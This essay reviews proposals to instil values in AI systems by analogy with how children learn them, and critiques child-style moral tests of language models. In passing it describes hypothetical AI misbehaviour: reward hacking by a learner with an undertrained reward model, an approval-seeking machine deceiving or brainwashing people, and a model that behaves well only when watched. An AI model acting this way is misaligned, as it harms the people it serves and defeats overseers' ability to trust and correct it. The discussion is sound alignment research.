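Companies usually train a language model first to predict huge amounts of text, then to be helpful and harmless, using human ratings and other methods. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) compares this second stage to civilising an adult raised by wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge. Harmful tendencies may survive the second stage and emerge later.

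Minai proposes training machines in stages. At each stage, a machine would learn values suited to what it can currently perceive, think and do, and those values would keep limiting its choices as it became more capable. Minai compares this to a child who learns to avoid tantrums and later becomes a more responsible adult, or a puppy whose owner house-trains it early. Minai hopes that violating such deep values would become "mentally intolerable" for the machine. The aim is "bounded alignment", which means behaving in ways that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time.

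It isn't clear what would make the early values last. Minai expects advanced machines to keep learning for as long as they run, and warns that this could erase any "factory settings" for good behaviour. Values learned in an early stage could fade in the same way. The tantrum example does not show that early lessons last, because a child who finds self-control easy at three may still find it easy as an adult, whatever the parents did.

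Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, make a more specific proposal for language models. They would have an existing model rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single narrator. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would follow a first-person statement that the narrator is reading it today. Information about forestry might come from a kind grandfather in the story, who also talks about looking after the land. The training text would run from simple to complex, starting with definitions of honesty and ending with ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

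Aydin and colleagues hope that a model trained this way could not easily separate its skills from its values. They report no experiment, but engineers could test the idea without knowing anything about children. They could train two models on the same facts, one from ordinary text and one from the rewritten version, then train both on harmful material and compare how quickly their behaviour got worse. The model trained on the rewritten version might not do better, because learning to predict a kind narrator teaches it how kind narrators write, and it might still be able to use everything else it knows when writing as an unkind one.

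### Turning approval into a motive

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) ran experiments to try to explain why children keep behaving as their parents taught them when the parents are out of the room. By contrast, a program that learns from rewards normally stops doing something once the rewards stop.

In one simulation, a learner moves around a grid of 25 squares, one of which is green. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward and gains 0.4 for reaching the green square while a simulated caregiver is present. A five-step trip to the square therefore gains about 0.175 points with the caregiver there and loses 0.225 once the caregiver has gone. An ordinary learner stopped going to the square soon after the caregiver left.

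Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner a second neural network, which used the caregiver's past rewards to predict what the caregiver would reward. This learner's utility was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the second network's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction takes over when the caregiver leaves. This learner kept going to the green square with no measurable loss in performance. After training with one obstacle, it could also use its internal reward to learn to cope with five.

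The same method also taught the learner to help. In another set of grids, a boulder blocked a second character's path, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that character reached its goal. The learner moved the boulder out of the way and kept doing so in new grids after the caregiver had gone.

The method failed when the second network had too little training data. Each doubling of the number of rewards it was trained on cut its error about tenfold. With a twelfth of the data, the learner earned more and more internal reward while reaching the caregiver's goal less often. In one case it went round in loops. Christian's book describes a similar problem in parenting, in which the economist Joshua Gans gives a daughter sweets for helping her little brother use the toilet, and she starts giving him lots of water to earn more.

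The model shows that internalised approval could keep a behaviour going, but not that children come to help this way. Its learner has no motive to help until it is rewarded, whereas toddlers may already have one. In Warneken and Tomasello's 2008 experiment, toddlers who had received a toy cube for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing. The model would need a separate motive to explain this. The model fits better with the finding that infants of more insistent mothers help strangers more, but that finding is a correlation.

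Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies already use to train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and developers use its predictions to train the model. Minai dismisses this kind of training as superficial, as do Aydin and colleagues. An engineer therefore can't choose a method from the advice to "learn values as children do", since it can be a reason to replace the current method or a description of how that method works.

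### Building in social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, is more interested in what children bring to their upbringing. He divides the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that supplies the rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this picture and suggests that research on how the hardwired subsystem guides the learning one could help align AI. If engineers built an AI that learned like a brain, they would have to choose its rewards themselves.

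*Social drives 1* (2025), by Byrnes, describes two rewards that might make people kind. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend thinks well of you. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), also by Byrnes, proposes a brain circuit that could produce both rewards, but the circuit is hypothetical. The same circuit would also make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to pick fights with them, and Byrnes would leave those drives out of a machine.

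A machine motivated by sympathy alone could be disastrous. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines one that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips because it wants them to feel good. A desire for approval is supposed to prevent this, since people who care what others think often come to take pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes. But a powerful machine that wanted approval might get it by deceiving or brainwashing people.

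Byrnes considers whether people behave well partly because they fear getting caught. If so, a machine with nothing to fear from anyone might stop behaving well. Byrnes thinks pride in one's own honesty can survive without that fear, but only if it develops in the right way. One suggestion is to give the machine an inborn dislike of confusion, in the hope that it will come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

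Byrnes does not think engineers should copy human instincts exactly, because people who have those instincts also have human bodies, live in human cultures, and grow up at human speed. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes also admits to "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work" on advanced AI.

The infant findings are a weak test of this theory. The theory assumes that babies have simple detectors for people, such as a sensitivity to faces and voices, but not that they prefer helpers. Newborns do look more at face-like patterns. Experiments on anonymous helping are not much of a test either, because the theory allows for toddlers to help or not help when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks people can find it rewarding just to imagine being approved of, so a drive for approval could explain helping even without an audience.

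### A lever without the machine

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that nobody could make an AI kind just by giving it kind parents. He called this mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this power and takes it home, after which their own ship can pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to.

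Yudkowsky thinks upbringing affects children through machinery in the brain that responds to it. Parents notice upbringing because it varies from family to family, but they don't notice the machinery because it is much the same in every child. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more complex genes than one that always grows it, because it also has to sense the cold. Similarly, it should be harder to design a machine that becomes kind if people raise it well than one that is kind however it is raised.

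Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment illustrates the point, although they don't present it that way. Their two learners had the same caregiver and the same rewards, but only one kept its values when the caregiver left, because the researchers had given it an extra network that could respond to the upbringing.

Language models make part of Yudkowsky's argument look dated. He doubted that programmers would write out humanlike emotional responses line by line, but language models pick up a great deal from human text without anyone coding it. Rewriting their training text would change them, but the argument still applies to the assumption that text describing a loving childhood will affect a network as a loving childhood affects a child.

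A child can also learn the wrong lesson from a good upbringing. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a story psychologists tell, in which parents punish a child for stealing. The child might learn not to steal at all, or not to steal when someone might notice. Both lessons produce the same behaviour while the parents are watching. A training method that rewards only what people can see has the same problem.

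### Can genes specify values?

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, questions how much of human morality could be inborn. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn what a tree is, but they cannot know before training which parts of its network will represent trees, so they cannot wire a reward to those parts. Turner thinks evolution faced the same problem. Genes can build a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eyes arrive at predictable places in the brain. They probably cannot build one for thoughts about death, family or cheating, because people learn those concepts, and where the concepts form in the brain may vary from person to person.

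If this is right, evolution must have produced people's concern for their families mostly through simple rewards and a general ability to learn. Turner considers this important for AI alignment because engineers might be able to use similar methods without first finding the concept of kindness inside a network.

Some replies to the essay suggest ways around the problem, such as genes building a crude detector that trains a better one. For example, a newly hatched chick imprints on a large moving object, which is usually its mother, and soon learns to recognise her in particular. Because the first detector is crude, chicks sometimes become attached to people or even gliders. Turner answers that a chick can see a large moving object, so the example does not show that genes can find an abstract concept.

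Another reply is that animals regulated hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. As the cortex learns to predict these bodily states, its concepts become connected to them. For example, the thought of a dangerous stranger with a weapon triggers a fear response that predates the cortex. Turner agreed that the essay should have said more about this, but asked what evidence showed that genes can influence abstract concepts this way.

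*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise Turner's wider theory of values. But even if differences in people's values are partly genetic, this would not show that genes specify the values directly. If one person's genes made company slightly more rewarding to them than to someone else, the two could have very different values after 20 years of experience. One commenter on the critique guesses that describing our inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

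In the essay, Turner at first put the chance that genes can reach several such concepts at under 4%. Turner raised this estimate to 8% and then lowered it to 3% in 2022, and raised it to 30% in 2024 after the invention of a training method that can direct what a network learns into chosen parts of the network.

Some infant and animal findings bear on this argument, although Turner does not discuss them. Helping is an abstract relation between one character's goal and another's action. If five-day-old babies recognise it, genes can do more than Turner thinks. If they merely like to see two things move in the same direction, as Geraci and colleagues allow, a simple visual detector would be enough to explain their preference. The chicks that expected hidden objects to stay put, despite thousands of events that suggested otherwise, are better evidence that genes can build in something abstract,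 but their expectation was about objects, and values may be different.

### What the texts cite

| Text | Evidence about children it cites | What it assumes about children |
|---|---|---|
| Minai | A 2014 review of how prosocial behaviour develops | Values learned early go on limiting what people do |
| Aydin and colleagues | None | Children can become decent without learning explicit rules |
| Rong and Kleiman-Weiner | A 2007 study of infants' expectations about caregivers, and older work on discipline and moral judgement | Children find social approval rewarding |
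| Byrnes (2026) | None for the social drives | Babies have innate detectors for people, and rewards linked to sympathy and approval |
| Yudkowsky | Children turning mixed speech into full languages, as an example | Children have inborn responses to how others treat them |
| Turner | None | The cortex probably starts out with random connections |

The three proposals for teaching values share a loose argument from childhood and cite none of the original experiments on newborn imitation, helpful characters or toddlers' helping. The failed replications therefore do not refute them, and the successful ones give them little direct support.

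### The argument in three steps

That argument can be set out as follows:

1. Children reliably acquire good values.
2. They do so by a particular mechanism, such as imitation, internalised approval or an inborn wish to help.
3. A machine with the same mechanism and similar experience would acquire good values too.

Whether children reliably acquire good values depends on what counts as good. Most people don't murder anyone, but whole societies have accepted slavery, and their children learned to accept it too. Byrnes notes that sympathy often makes people look away from suffering instead of relieving it. Minai readily accepts that a machine would be no better than a well-behaved person. That may be good enough for a robot waiter, but is less reassuring for a machine with far more power than any person has had.

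The infant experiments end long before adulthood, so none of them tests whether children grow up to be good. The babies in ManyBabies 4 chose at random, which does not show that children fail to become good later, just as a unanimous choice of the helper would not have shown that those babies would grow up to be good.

The replications matter much more to claims about the mechanism of moral learning. The evidence that newborns imitate is weak, which removes a reason to think that moral learning begins with an inborn ability to copy people, though older children certainly do copy. The null result on babies' preference for helpers removes much of the support for an inborn standard that babies use to judge how others behave. A developmental programme that relied on such a standard would need another explanation of where it comes from.

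Toddlers' helping is a much firmer finding, but it mostly concerns small favours and does not show that the wish to help is unlearned.

No finding about infants shows that an early ability causes later values. To show that, researchers would have to change something in early childhood and follow the children for years, or at least find that early differences predict later ones. Oostenbroek and colleagues tested whether differences in newborn imitation predicted social behaviour at 18 months and found no link.

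### If it isn't inborn, is it learned?

A failed replication does not show that children learn their values from scratch, because it covers only one test at one age. Some traits appear late without being taught, as adult teeth do. The inborn part could also be simpler than the ability researchers tested for. Babies might be born with no preference for helpers but with an interest in faces and a liking for approval, from which they later learn to value help.

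The choice between innate and learned can be misleading. A comment Turner quotes describes an old dispute about why newly hatched chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought pecking was innate, but Zing-Yang Kuo traced it to movements chicks make inside the egg. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman concluded that calling a behaviour innate explains nothing about how it develops. Calling it learned also explains little unless we know what the learner started with and what it learned from.

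Comparing machines with children has the same limits here as it did for physics learned from video. Even if a language model learned to behave kindly from text alone, children might still have inborn kindness. And even if children have an inborn drive to be kind, a machine may not need one.

### Whose childhood?

Minai's stages and Aydin and colleagues' ordered training text both suggest a normal path for learning values. Most child-development research comes from Western countries, so it cannot show that this path is universal. If all the children in a study grow up in similar homes, a universal path and a path created by those homes would produce the same results.

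Even basic perception can depend on where people grow up. A passage quoted in the replies to Turner's essay describes a 1966 study of how children and adults in 16 societies saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not see the illusion. Children already differed between societies, so according to the passage, studying children is no substitute for studying a wide range of populations.

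This is even more likely to apply to helping and sharing, which adults encourage differently in different places. For example, an engineer who based a training programme on the British families that Vreden and colleagues studied might include a lot of explaining, although explaining made no detectable difference to helping in those families.

A broader sample would help, but it would not determine which values a machine should learn. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that some families encourage curiosity and others discourage it. A method that passes on the caregiver's values will pass on whichever attitude the caregiver holds.

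### Would a machine turn out the same?

Even if psychologists found the mechanism by which children learn values, a machine would also need similar experience, and even the most childlike proposals offer something quite different. Aydin and colleagues' model would read scripted conversations with a grandfather who never responds to it. A child depends on adults for years, cannot overpower them, and grows up among other children of about the same strength. If fairness develops partly because other children hit back, reading about fairness may not be enough for a machine to learn it.

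Minai gives a strong version of this objection. Advanced machines may have different senses, bodies and needs from ours, and may be able to copy themselves, so they may not experience the world in ways we would understand. Minai concludes that engineers should make them more like animals. But a partial resemblance may not be enough, and nobody knows which similarities matter.

A machine does not have to be like a child to learn good values. Engineers can check what it has learned, change its rewards and start again, which parents cannot do. The comparison with children is a useful source of ideas to test on the machine.

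### Child experiments as moral tests

Researchers have also used child-development experiments to test language models' understanding of morality. *Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023) turned 12 experiments into written questions for LaMDA, an early Google model. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant completely correct and as good as a child's. In a pilot, LaMDA cited some of the original papers, which suggested they were in its training data, so the researchers changed the names, objects and colours in the questions.

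| Kind of task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | 4.33 |
| Perception | 2.91 |
| Theory of mind | 2.86 |
| Causal reasoning | 1.34 |

In the helper task, LaMDA read about one character who helped another and one who got in the way, and said which it would prefer to deal with. It scored a perfect 5 on this task, but 4.28 and 3.62 on two tasks based on Warneken and Tomasello's helping experiment, where it lost points because it sometimes offered to help people who had dropped things on purpose. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the core of social and moral understanding may be discoverable through language.

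This may be true, but the perfect score is weak evidence for it. A model that always chooses the helper is not behaving like the babies in ManyBabies 4. Kosoy and colleagues describe their tasks as well replicated, although at least one laboratory had already failed to find the preference for helpers. They also cite an odd source for the helper task, a 2013 paper by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom whose title includes the claim that infants "prefer those who harm dissimilar others".

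Putting the experiment into words also changes what it measures. A baby's choice of a helpful puppet is interesting because the baby has read no stories and does not know what answer the experimenter hopes for. A language model has seen many stories in which people like those who help them. Its answer shows that it knows what people usually say, which is useful, but does not show what it would do if helping someone made its own task harder.

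The same change affects the comparison between kinds of task. LaMDA scored only 1.64 on a written version of Karen Wynn's arithmetic experiment, and Kosoy and colleagues contrast its results with those of five-month-olds. But the babies in Wynn's experiment may only have noticed that a doll was missing, while LaMDA had to give a number. LaMDA is also several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

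Newer tests have moved away from familiar stories. *Reading the Room* and *NormGym*, for instance, used arbitrary rules, but an agent can learn such a rule without caring about anyone. The test with dropped and discarded objects, suggested earlier for household robots, could be adapted for software agents. An agent on a shared computer system could find a file that a colleague had deleted, either by accident or on purpose. Restoring the file would take time the agent needed for its own work, and the agent would have no reason to think anyone would check.
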